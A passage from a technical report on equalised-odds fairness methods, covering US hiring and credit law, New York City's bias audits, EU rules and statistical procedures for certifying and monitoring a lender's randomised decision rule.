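Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology who wrote a report on fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, has criticised "naïve optimization" for leaving this sort of choice open. In an interview for *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the university's news magazine, Cursor, she said that a developer can satisfy a fairness constraint in countless ways, many of which may have little to do with the reason for wanting it. Flagging more Dutch people at random is an example, if the aim was to spare migrants needless investigations.

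### Equal error rates and useless flags

Base rates of 47 and 60 per cent are far higher than the city should have expected among ordinary applicants. If instead 6 per cent of Dutch and 9 per cent of non-Dutch applications warrant investigation, and both groups stay at (0.417, 0.563), equalised odds still holds exactly, as the invariance result for group-wise prior shift implies.

The rule would now flag about 43 per cent of applicants in each group, roughly six times the share that caseworkers flagged. Of 1,000 Dutch applicants, it would flag 426, 392 of them wrongly. Of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would flag 430, 380 of them wrongly. About nine in ten flags would be mistakes, and the rule would still miss 44 per cent of the applications that warranted investigation. The officer who checks each flag might clear many of the wrongly flagged applicants quickly, but the rule would do little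 to screen applications if it sent two-fifths of them to that officer.

Most of the problem comes from the original model rather than the adjustment. At the same base rates, about nine in ten of that model's flags would also be wrong, because its T is not much higher than its F in either group. The random flags make this worse, because among 1,000 Dutch applicants they would add 149 wrong flags and find only 7 more applications that warranted investigation.

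The rule would be worth using only if missing such an application did at least 7 to 12 times as much harm as a wrong flag, depending on the mix of applicants. Otherwise, flagging nobody would satisfy equalised odds with the least harm.

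## Hiring in the United States: what audits count and what the law forbids

An American employer that used the method of Hardt and colleagues to choose job applicants would face two legal problems. Regulators and local auditors compare selection rates, which can differ widely even when error rates match. Federal law also bars employers from using different cutoff scores for different races or sexes, and the method depends on such cutoffs. In hiring, a positive outcome means the applicant would do the job well, and a false positive is an interview or offer for someone who would not.

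Both problems arise under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination. Title VII prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating a person worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It can also prohibit practices with a disparate impact, which exclude more of one group than another even though the employer applies them to everyone. The Supreme Court established disparate-impact liability in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). Duke Power had required applicants to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance.

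Since 1991 the statute has set out three steps for such a case. The worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative with less impact.

### The four-fifths rule

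In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under their four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Because this is a rule of thumb, agencies may act on a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant, and may disregard a larger one based on only a few people. An employer that fails the test can still defend its practice at the second step.

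A rule that satisfies equalised odds can fail, as the lender's did with a ratio of 0.75. Suppose 50 per cent of one group of applicants and 35 per cent of another would do a job well. Each of the three tools below has the same error rates in both groups.

| Tool | T | F | Selection rate, first group | Selection rate, second group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0 | 50% | 35% | 0.70 |
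| Good | 0.80 | 0.10 | 45% | 34.5% | 0.77 |
| Poor | 0.60 | 0.30 | 45% | 40.5% | 0.90 |

Only the poor tool passes. If a is the group with the higher base rate, the four-fifths rule requires

F + π_b(T − F) ≥ 0.8 × (F + π_a(T − F)),

which rearranges to

F/(T − F) ≥ 4π_a − 5π_b.

If the lower base rate is at least four-fifths of the higher one, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and any useful tool with equal error rates passes. Otherwise, the tool passes only if it makes enough false positives. Here the right-hand side is 0.25, while F/(T − F) is 0.14 for the good tool and 1 for the poor one, so only the poor tool passes.

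The ratio also changes with the applicant pool. If the second group's base rate rose from 35 to just over 37 per cent, the good tool would pass with the same error rates. A recruitment drive that attracted many weaker applicants from that group would lower the ratio. An employer could therefore pass one year and fail the next without changing its tool.

An employer can apply the four-fifths rule without data on job performance. Performance matters mainly at the second step, where the Guidelines call for employers to validate a selection procedure. One way to do this is to show that its results predict important elements of work behaviour. That is evidence that the tool works, but the tool could still miss far more of the good applicants in one group than in another.

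### New York City's bias audits

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

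The auditor must report an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The auditor calculates these ratios separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The auditor does not have to report T, F or PPV, or find out whether the people selected did well.

The city's rule includes an example with 2,571 applicants. Women have an impact ratio of 0.98 and black applicants 0.84. Among groups defined by both sex and race, only Native American women fall below four-fifths. The tool selected 7 of 17, which gives them a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor could also have left that ratio out, since auditors may exclude any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data if the summary gives a reason and the group's selection rate.

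Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, and DCWP explains in its answers to employers' questions that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit, although other discrimination laws still apply. The rule's second example is a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". In that example, 25 per cent of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75 per cent of Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. Under Local Law 144, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool.

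For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, whatever cutoff the employer uses. This comparison can miss a large gap among the highest scorers. Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. About 54 per cent of one group and 46 per cent of the other score above the median, so the ratio is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5 per cent, it selects about 6 per cent of the first group and 4 per cent of the second, and the ratio is 0.66.

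The auditor may also pool data from several employers. If a tool selected 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women at one company, and the reverse at another with as many applicants of each sex, the pooled impact ratio would be 1.00. An employer can rely on pooled results if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. In the second case, its applicants' base rates may be quite different from those in the audit.

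In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025 and found that the city handled complaints inconsistently and did little proactive enforcement (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). They checked 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). DCWP agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

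Missing audits are hard to detect. DCWP had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to a notice about the Comptroller's findings on the website 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Some employers may not need an audit, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An outsider who finds no published audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, uses AI in a lesser role or doesn't use it. Fines are also modest for a large company. The maximum is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation, so 30 days of use without an audit could cost up to $44,000.

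### Separate cutoffs

In the 1980s the US Employment Service, which referred job seekers to employers, converted scores on a general aptitude test into percentiles within racial groups. A black applicant who outscored half of black test takers got the same reported score as a white applicant who outscored half of white test takers. Congress banned this practice, known as race-norming, in 1991 by adding section 703(l) to Title VII.

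Section 703(l) forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cutoff scores or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban covers hiring and promotion.

Section 703(l) forbids the 2016 method because its group-specific thresholds are different cutoff scores. An employer that accepted a random fifth of the applicants who failed a test, but only in one group, would also be altering results on the basis of group membership. Replacing the random selection with a smooth curve or a repeatable draw would not avoid the prohibition, because an applicant's chance of selection would still depend on their group. Good intentions are no defence, and the statute also rules out business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination.

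It is less clear whether a program that reads CVs counts as a test, because Congress did not define "employment related tests". An employer could argue that its applicants never took one. But anyone the employer would have accepted if they had belonged to another group could still claim disparate treatment. The Supreme Court allowed some voluntary affirmative action plans under Title VII in 1979 and 1987, but both decisions came before section 703(l), and neither concerned separate cutoffs on a test.

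An employer can lawfully lower the cutoff for everyone. In the example with normally distributed scores, interviewing the top half instead of the top 5 per cent would raise the ratio from 0.66 to 0.85. But the employer would have to interview ten times as many people, and the two groups' error rates would generally still differ.

### Using group data before the decision

Developers can use group data without giving the finished tool access to anyone's group. They can test a model's error rates by group, choose between several models on that basis, or train one model under a fairness requirement. Every applicant then faces the same formula and cutoff. In their census experiments, Cruz and Hardt found that group thresholds did at least as well as every rival method. For American hiring, the practical advice is reversed, because methods that use group data only in training have a much better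 chance of being legal.

How much better is disputed, and both sides cite Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates did better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But the Court accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Training a model looks more like designing a test than discarding its results, since no applicant has a score yet.

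The wording of the statute also supports this view. A worker can win at the third step by pointing to an alternative with less impact, and an employer can't know whether one exists unless it compares the options by group. According to the law firm Seyfarth, EEOC Commissioner Kotagal made a similar argument, defending collecting demographic data as necessary for disparate-impact analyses, validation studies and employers' own assessments.

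The Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, makes the opposing case in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion requested by the EEOC's chair. In its view, even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, because members of some group lose out. For example, a developer who wanted a model to select more women might give extra weight to types of experience that are more common among women. The model would not use anyone's sex as an input, but some men would lose places because of the developer's aim. The office also objects that employers often can't know whether a practice has an adverse impact until they study it by group, so the Guidelines bring race into the evaluation of nearly every practice.

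This argues more strongly against choosing a model for its racial results than against measuring those results. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, and it requires workers to prove that an alternative would have less impact, which they cannot do without group data. It does not explain what an employer should do after learning of an equally effective alternative with less impact. On its reading, refusing the alternative suggests discriminatory intent, but adopting it to change the racial balance would also be discrimination.

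Seeking equal error rates is different from setting a target for racial balance, but an employer that does so would still be choosing a model partly by its effects on each race. Reporting error rates by group carries less legal risk than acting on them, because reporting changes nobody's result.

### Credit and European law

Hardt and colleagues illustrated their method with credit scores, but an American lender could not lawfully use it to equalise error rates by race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction, and the regulation that implements it generally bars lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Lenders generally can't ask about these traits either, except mainly for home loans. Other lenders may therefore lack the group labels needed even to test for equalised odds, and would have to estimate them,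 for example from surnames and addresses. Lenders must also give refused applicants specific reasons, which would be difficult if a random draw had decided the outcome.

In the European Union, data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as racial or ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 10 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data as an exception, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include tools for hiring and for assessing creditworthiness. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also limit access to the sensitive data and delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first. Sex and age are not on the list of sensitive data, so developers can process them under the ordinary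 rules. The exception suits training and testing better than group thresholds, which require each applicant's group at the time of the decision. It also doesn't settle whether different thresholds would be lawful under European discrimination law.

### Disparate impact in late 2026

Federal agencies now largely oppose disparate-impact liability. Executive Order 14281 rejected it in 2025, and the Justice Department says the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 helps implement that order. According to the opinion, the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, because they allow liability for unequal results whatever the employer's likely intent, and so push employers towards racial quotas.

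The Office of Legal Counsel would allow disparate-impact claims only within three limits. An employer would need to show only that its practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and the office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are related to the job. Workers would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, and identify an alternative that has less impact and works just as well, taking cost into account. The National Women's Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, describes this alternative more loosely, as a different policy that would meet the employer's needs without the same unjustified harm.

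These limits would make an impact ratio much less important. The good tool in the earlier example, with a ratio of 0.77, would be easy to defend because it predicts job performance. The poor tool, at 0.90, would not count as an alternative because it makes many more mistakes. A worker would need to find a tool that was as accurate and as cheap but selected more of the second group.

The opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and judges may disagree with the office's reading. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

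The EEOC may also stop collecting the data that such tests often use. In July 2026 it voted 2–1 to propose ending the EEO-1 report (Greene 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to use this form to report their workforce by sex, race and job type. The vote opened a public comment period but did not end the requirement.

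The Uniform Guidelines may also be withdrawn. By October 2026 the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are probably the Uniform Guidelines, since the EEOC's chair had already indicated that a future proposal would address the issues raised in the June opinion. If the agencies withdraw them, the four-fifths rule will lose its official federal basis. New York's auditors would still have to calculate impact ratios, because the city wrote the formula into its own rule. But that rule takes its racial and sex categories from the EEO-1 form, so the city might need to define its own categories.

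Several states have moved in the opposite direction. Regulations that took effect in California in October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems, and make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence in a lawsuit. Since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups in effect, even unintentionally, and from using postcodes as a proxy for those groups. New Jersey's disparate-impact rules, adopted in December 2025, also cover automated hiring tools. None of these states requires equal error rates, but an employer in California that stopped testing because of the federal opinion could weaken its defence in state court.

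## A fairness certificate for a deployed classifier

Suppose the lender with groups A and B asks an outside auditor to certify its randomised rule. The rule accepts a random fifth of the A applicants its model rejects, which should move A's rates (F, T) from (0.10, 0.60) to B's rates, (0.28, 0.68). Half of A's applicants and a fifth of B's would repay. The certificate could read as follows.

| Part | Entry |
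|---|---|
| Rule | The current model, with a 20% chance of acceptance for A applicants it rejects and none for B applicants it rejects |
| Criterion | Equalised odds |
| Tolerance | The groups' values of F differ by less than 5 percentage points, and so do their values of T |
| Confidence | If either gap is really 5 points or more, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of issuing the certificate |
| Population | Everyone in A or B who applies for this loan, counted once each |
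| Outcome | Default means falling at least 90 days behind within 18 months |
| Period | 12 months from issue |
| Shift covered | Base rates between 40% and 60% in A and between 10% and 30% in B, while the features of repayers and of defaulters in each group stay the same |

The certificate has to name its criterion because a classifier can do well on one and badly on another. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) examined a model trained for demographic parity on census data. Its selection rates for men and women differed by less than half a percentage point, but its true positive rates differed by 32 points. Similarly, the lender's certificate would not show that the lender's selection rates satisfy the four-fifths rule. Hardt and colleagues also warn that even satisfying equalised odds doesn't prove a rule fair.

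The population entry counts people rather than applications because A applicants who can reapply get a new random draw each time, which raises A's error rates above B's. The auditor should also publish each group's false positive and true positive rates, with and without the random draw, so readers can see that matching B raises A's false positive rate by 18 points and its true positive rate by only 8.

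### From matching rates to a statistical test

The lender chose the 20 per cent chance because it made the rates match in past data. Rechecking those data would show a gap of zero even if the match were partly luck, so the auditor needs new cases. In that sample, the auditor calculates the gap T_A − T_B and its standard error,

SE = √(T_A(1 − T_A)/n_A + T_B(1 − T_B)/n_B),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people in each group who would repay. The same formula works for F, with defaulters in place of repayers.

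An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a gap of zero. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, argue that such a test cannot provide positive evidence of fairness. With a small sample, the test can easily miss a large gap, as at the college. But with 50,000 repayers in each group, it would usually fail the lender over a one-point gap, even though that gap is well within the tolerance.

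They recommend an equivalence test instead, a method that drug regulators use to check that two medicines have nearly the same effect. The lender passes only if the data rule out a gap of 5 points or more in either direction. This means the interval from 1.645 standard errors below the measured gap to 1.645 above it must lie between −5 and +5 points. This is a 90 per cent interval, but it limits the risk of a false certificate to 5 per cent because the true gap can be too large in only one direction.

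Both F and T have to pass for the certificate to be issued. Running two tests needs no correction, because a false certificate can be issued only if a gap that is truly too large passes its test, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time. An auditor who tested 58 subgroups and certified whichever ones passed would need a correction.

Huang and Hooker also distinguish failure from insufficient information. For the lender, failure could mean that the interval for F or T lies entirely outside the tolerance. If an interval straddles the limit, the auditor needs more data. With 100 repayers per group, the interval for T is the estimate plus or minus about 11 points, so the lender could not pass, whatever the estimate.

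### How many people the auditor needs

At T = 0.68, estimating the gap to within 5 points with 95 per cent confidence takes

n = 2 × 0.68 × 0.32 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 670

people in each group who would repay. In A, about 1,340 applicants would include that many. In B, the auditor needs about 3,300 applicants at a base rate of 20 per cent and 6,700 if the rate falls to 10 per cent. F needs about 620 defaulters per group, which samples of these sizes already include.

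That sample is large enough for an estimate but usually too small for a certificate. Even if the true gap in T were zero, the lender would pass the equivalence test for T only about a quarter of the time, because passing requires a measured gap under about one point.

| Aim | Repayers per group | B applicants at a 20% base rate | B applicants at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap in T to within 5 points | 670 | 3,300 | 6,700 |
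| 80% chance of passing on T if the true gap is zero | 1,500 | 7,500 | 15,000 |
| 80% chance of passing on T if the true gap is 3 points | 6,700 | 34,000 | 67,000 |

A small lender may never have this many cases, and its audits will often be inconclusive. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a rule for deciding whether to correct the model, collect more data, monitor, or do nothing. The decision depends on the size of the gap, the probability that it is large enough to matter, the width of the interval and the number of positive cases in the smaller group.

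Under a rule based only on the measured gap, 32 of 38 audits of benchmark datasets would have led to correction. Under the researchers' rule, 8 of those 32 would have led to correction, 20 to collecting more data and 4 to monitoring. In simulations, where the right answer was known, the researchers' rule produced far fewer false alarms and missed fewer real problems than the gap-only rule. It did worst when serious bias was rare, because it delayed action too long while evidence was collected. If the lender's audit is inconclusive, collecting more data would usually be the right response, but the auditor should not issue a certificate in the meantime.

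### Auditing the coin

An auditor's margin of error depends on the source of randomness in the data. Huang and Hooker show that common audits of insurance prices wrongly treat prices as partly random, although a pricing program always quotes the same price for the same details. They tested quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers for proxy discrimination, in which a permitted factor stands in for a protected trait. The test flagged none of the companies with the usual margin-of-error formula and 16 with the corrected one.

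The lender's rule for A is random. If the auditor sees only one decision per applicant, this randomness adds to the sampling noise. The auditor can remove the added noise by asking for each person's probability of acceptance and averaging those probabilities. Among A's repayers, 60 per cent have a probability of 1 and 40 per cent have a probability of 0.2. The average is 0.68 either way, but the variance falls from 0.218 to 0.154. Among A's defaulters, it falls from 0.202 to 0.058, because the lender randomises the decision for nine in ten of them.

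With these probabilities, the auditor needs about 570 repayers per group instead of 670, and about 400 defaulters instead of 620. For a yes/no model, the lender has to disclose only four numbers: the chance of final acceptance in each group for people the model accepts and for those it rejects.

The auditor should also check that the lender uses the probabilities it reports. Of 1,000 group A applicants whom the model rejects, about 175 to 225 should be accepted by coin toss. Among these 1,000, acceptance should also be unrelated to income, address or anything else on file. If richer applicants are accepted more often, staff may be overriding the coin toss, and the reported probabilities are wrong.

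The certificate then describes the rule rather than the random outcomes of a single year. In a year with 1,000 repayers in A, the coin flips alone could move the share of them who get loans by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction.

### Testing as outcomes arrive

Loans take months to succeed or fail, so an auditor may want to test the results as they come in and stop early. Repeating an ordinary test would give the lender a new chance to pass every month. Pitsiorlas and colleagues instead use a sequential test. After each case, it compares the best explanation of the data with a gap of at most 5 points to the best explanation with a larger gap. The test stops when one fits much better than the other, when the auditor runs out of cases, or after 4,000 cases.

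They tried this on neural networks that predicted income from two census datasets, with 20 runs for each model. When men's and women's selection rates differed by 17 percentage points, about 200 cases were enough on average. When they differed by 9 points, the average was about 2,400 cases, and at least a quarter of the runs were inconclusive.

True positive rates were harder to audit because only people with high incomes count towards them. For two models with gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points, 70 to 80 per cent of runs were inconclusive. No model with too large a gap passed in any run, but one model with an acceptable gap failed in 2 of its 20 runs.

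For the two models with inconclusive runs, Pitsiorlas and colleagues report that checking all 3,362 available cases always gave the right answer. This result was guaranteed, because they had used the same cases to define the right answer.

In one dataset, using the model's raw scores reduced the number of cases needed to audit selection rates from about 2,400 to 700. Using the scores did not consistently help with true positive rates, and this method tests average scores rather than decisions.

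The method would need adjusting before an auditor could use it for certificates. Its stopping limits are meant to give a 5 per cent risk of failing an acceptable model and a 20 per cent risk of clearing an unacceptable one, but the researchers don't guarantee either figure. An auditor who considers a false certificate the worse mistake should swap the two percentages. The lender would also need a version that tests both F and T.

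### Counting the uncertainty in both groups

Tang and colleagues issue a certificate when a test fails to find a gap. They calculate their intervals by empirical likelihood, which starts with equal weight on every person in the sample and measures how far the weights would have to move to produce a given gap. If a small change is enough, that gap is plausible. The method doesn't assume that the data follow a particular distribution, but it requires independent cases and groups that are not extremely small.

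In simulations with two groups and 2,000 cases, the 95 per cent confidence regions from empirical likelihood contained the true values 94.8 per cent of the time. Regions from the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, did so only 90 per cent of the time. A faster version of empirical likelihood finished the simulations in under a second, while the bootstrap took over 16 minutes. These tests measured prediction errors against a known target, which is easier than comparing two estimated rates.

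In their analysis of COMPAS, they report that PPV was between 1.8 and 5.8 points higher for black defendants than for white defendants. That interval is as narrow as it would be if the white rate were known exactly, although that rate comes from only about 850 people. Allowing for chance in both groups widens the interval to between just under zero and 7.7 points. COMPAS fails a test for zero difference on the reported interval but narrowly passes on the wider one.

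*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) replaces the requirement of zero difference between groups with a chosen tolerance. Its main procedure calculates a lower bound for the gap and certifies a violation when the bound exceeds the tolerance. On the COMPAS data, it certified a violation at a tolerance of 1 point but not at 3, so an auditor who picked the tolerance after seeing the data could choose the verdict.

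The theory behind this procedure holds only if the uncertainty in the comparison group is negligible, which is doubtful with 850 people. Including both groups' uncertainty gives a lower bound of about 0.6 points at 95 per cent confidence, which is too low to establish even a 1-point violation.

A lender with few records would rarely have a violation certified against it, and would easily pass a test for zero difference, because real differences are hard to detect in small samples. The absence of a certified violation therefore does not establish compliance. The lender's certificate needs the equivalence test, with both groups' uncertainty in the standard error.

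The tolerance paper also describes more sensitive tests for screening, when missing a problem is worse than raising a false alarm. In one simulation of 26 small groups, all exactly at the tolerance, the most sensitive test flagged at least one group in 90 per cent of audits, compared with 5 per cent for the main procedure. When every group was well over the tolerance, the most sensitive test flagged 59 per cent of them, compared with 29 per cent for the main procedure. An auditor could use such a test between certificates to decide when to look more closely.

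### When the lender updates the model

The certificate covers one version of the model, but the lender may retrain it before the year ends. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study an audit that allows for such changes. The lender tells the auditor what kinds of model it might adopt, and the auditor identifies candidates that would keep the audited property at its current level. The lender may then switch to any of them. The original model can be randomised, and the auditor doesn't need to know how it works.

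Their sample-size guarantees cover demographic parity, not F and T. Two models with the same selection rates can have very different error rates, so the lender could not rely on those guarantees for equalised odds. The guarantees also require large samples. For 1,000 candidate models, a tolerance of 5 points and 95 per cent confidence, the main term in their formula is about 86,000 labelled cases. An auditor usually needs fewer in practice, because the guarantees are designed to hold for every possible population.

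The experiments on COMPAS and student records used neural networks or random forests instead of a simple model, and far fewer cases. According to the text, the error in the estimated selection gap stayed below half a point. But the summary table lists errors of 2.3 and 0.8 points after 1,000 cases, so the estimates may be less precise than claimed.

For a single update, the auditor can run the new model on the people from the original audit, whose outcomes are known. A group's true positive rate cannot change by more than the share of its repayers whose chance of acceptance changed. If an update affects only 1 per cent of repayers in each group, the gap between two groups' true positive rates can grow by at most two percentage points. The auditor has to keep these cases secret, because a developer who could test against them repeatedly might fit the model to that sample.

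### Outcomes for refused applicants

So far, this report has assumed that the auditor knows who would repay, but a lender normally finds this out only for people who get loans. Researchers have called this the selective labels problem since at least 2017, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) is one recent attempt to draw statistical conclusions despite it.

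Data on accepted applicants alone can't show the gap. They all got loans, so T and F are both 1 in each group and the gap is always zero. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that training a decision rule to reduce the gap among accepted people can produce a rule that hides the true gap.

In group A, the coin solves the problem. The table shows what happens to 1,000 A applicants on average.

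| Group A | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 300 | 50 |
| Model rejects, coin accepts | 40 | 90 |
| Model rejects, coin refuses | 160 | 360 |

The lender never learns the outcomes in the last row. But it uses the coin to accept a random fifth of the people the model rejects, so it can count each person accepted this way as five. This correctly estimates that the model rejected 200 repayers and 450 defaulters. Adding the people the model accepted gives 500 of each, so T = 340/500 = 0.68 and F = 140/500 = 0.28.

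The estimate is less precise than one based on complete outcomes, because a few applicants accepted by coin flip represent many people. The auditor needs about 3.4 times as many A applicants for the same precision in T. The approach also fails if staff overrule the coin flips, because the applicants accepted that way would no longer be a random sample.

The lender does not randomise decisions for group B, so it never learns whether the applicants the model rejects would have repaid. Of 1,000 B applicants, it would see 136 repay and 224 default, but would have no outcomes for the other 640. Even if it knew that B's base rate was between 15 and 25 per cent, T, the share of repayers approved, could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.91, so the auditor cannot certify equalised odds from these records.

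The lender could obtain the missing outcomes by randomly accepting a small share of the B applicants whom the model rejects. If that share is 5 per cent, and the corresponding share for A rises from 20 to 24 per cent, both groups move to F = 0.316 and T = 0.696. Equalised odds still holds, and the lender gets some outcomes from every part of both groups.

This takes a long time and costs money. At 5 per cent, the auditor needs about 46,000 B applicants, about 14 times the 3,300 needed with complete outcomes. The lender would make about 1,500 extra loans to B, of which about 1,300 would default. Alternatively, it could accept everyone in a trial group of 3,300 B applicants, as the college did for a year. That would be much quicker but would produce about 1,900 extra defaults.

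When a lender uses a full score with two cutoffs, accepting applicants at random provides outcomes only for those who score between the cutoffs. The lender would still see no outcomes for applicants below the lower cutoff unless it sometimes accepted them too.

Outcomes can also be missing because they are expensive to collect. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) studies ways to estimate a gap in T from a few records with outcomes and many without, using 1,000 and 20,000 respectively in its simulations. Such methods could reduce the cost of following up borrowers, but if the only known outcomes come from accepted applicants, the auditor has to correct for that selection first.

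### Wrong or missing group labels

The lender needs a group label for each applicant to apply its rule, but the label may be wrong. A group B applicant whom the model rejects has no chance of a loan, while a group A applicant whom the model rejects has a one-in-five chance, so some people have a reason to misreport their group.

Random labelling errors make gaps look smaller. Suppose, for simplicity, that the groups have equal numbers of repayers and equal numbers of defaulters. If 10 per cent of the labels in each group are wrong, the measured gap is 80 per cent of the true gap, so a true gap of 6 points appears as 4.8 and seems to be within the tolerance. If 40 per cent are wrong, the measured gap is a fifth of the true gap, so a 20-point gap appears as 4.

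Errors in the group labels used to design the rule cause a separate problem. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, considered a developer who chooses the acceptance probabilities using faulty group labels but applies them using each person's true group. They proved that the adjustment does not widen either gap if two conditions hold. Among people with the same true group and outcome, the labelling errors must be unrelated to the model's decisions. Among people with the same outcome, the two groups' labelling error rates must add up to no more than 100 per cent.

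In the lender's case, with equal groups and 20 per cent of labels wrong, the model would appear to be at (0.136, 0.616) for A and (0.244, 0.664) for B. The lender would then give the A applicants whom the model rejects a 12.5 per cent chance of approval instead of 20 per cent. That would move A to (0.2125, 0.65) and shrink the gap in F from 18 points to 6.75. An auditor with equally faulty labels would measure the remaining gap as about 4 points, so the certificate would be wrong.

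The second condition is easy to meet, but the first often isn't. Awasthi and colleagues give counterexamples in which a moderate violation of the first condition makes a gap larger than it was before the adjustment. In one experiment on census data, they put labelling errors only among people the model had misclassified, and the gaps grew sharply even at a moderate error rate.

They also tested a more realistic case with a survey of 1,885 people about drug use. They guessed each person's sex from two personality traits and were wrong 40 per cent of the time. For amphetamine use, adjusting the predictions with these guesses reduced the gap in F from 10.6 to 6.5 points and the gap in T from 8.5 to 7.6. For cannabis use, the gap in F increased from 5.2 to 7.3 points, probably because the samples were small.

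An auditor can check a random subset of group labels against a better source, such as a survey, and use the result to correct the measured gap. The correction adds noise, so with 10 per cent of labels wrong, the audit needs about 1.6 times as many people to reach the same precision. If there are no labels, the auditor has to infer them, for example from surnames, and the errors in the inferred labels may well be related to the model's decisions. In their tolerance paper, Tang and colleagues leave audits with missing group labels to future research.

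### Monitoring and expiry

The certificate assumes that only base rates change during the year, which would leave F and T the same. The lender needs to watch for signs that something else has changed. It can measure selection rates and compare scores each month without waiting for outcomes.

If F = 0.28 and T = 0.68, base rates of 10 to 30 per cent in B give selection rates of 32 to 40 per cent. A selection rate outside that range means that B's base rate has left the certified range, that F or T has changed, or that the result is due to chance. With 1,000 B applicants a month, chance alone can move the selection rate by about 3 points. Asiaee and Aryan's formula for estimating the base rate from the selection rate would turn this into an error of about 7.5 points, so the lender should combine several months of data before drawing conclusions. A selection rate below 28 or above 68 per cent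 would be a clearer sign that F or T has changed, because no change in the base rate alone could produce it.

| Change | F and T | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates move within the stated ranges, and new scores still look like a mixture of old repayers' and defaulters' scores | Probably unchanged | Keep the certificate, and update forecasts of selection rates and PPV |
| Group B becomes a larger share of applicants | Unchanged if each group stays the same | Keep the certificate |
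| New base rates or costs make a different operating point cheaper | Change by a known amount | Choose new acceptance probabilities and recalculate the certificate |
| New scores no longer fit the mixture, or a selection rate stays outside its range | May have changed | Suspend the certificate until new outcomes arrive |
| The lender retrains or recalibrates the model | Unknown | End the certificate and test the new model on the stored audit cases |
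| Staff overrule the coin, or applicants get repeated draws | Probably changed | End the certificate |
| The lender enters a new region, offers a new loan or redefines default | Unknown | End the certificate and run a new audit |

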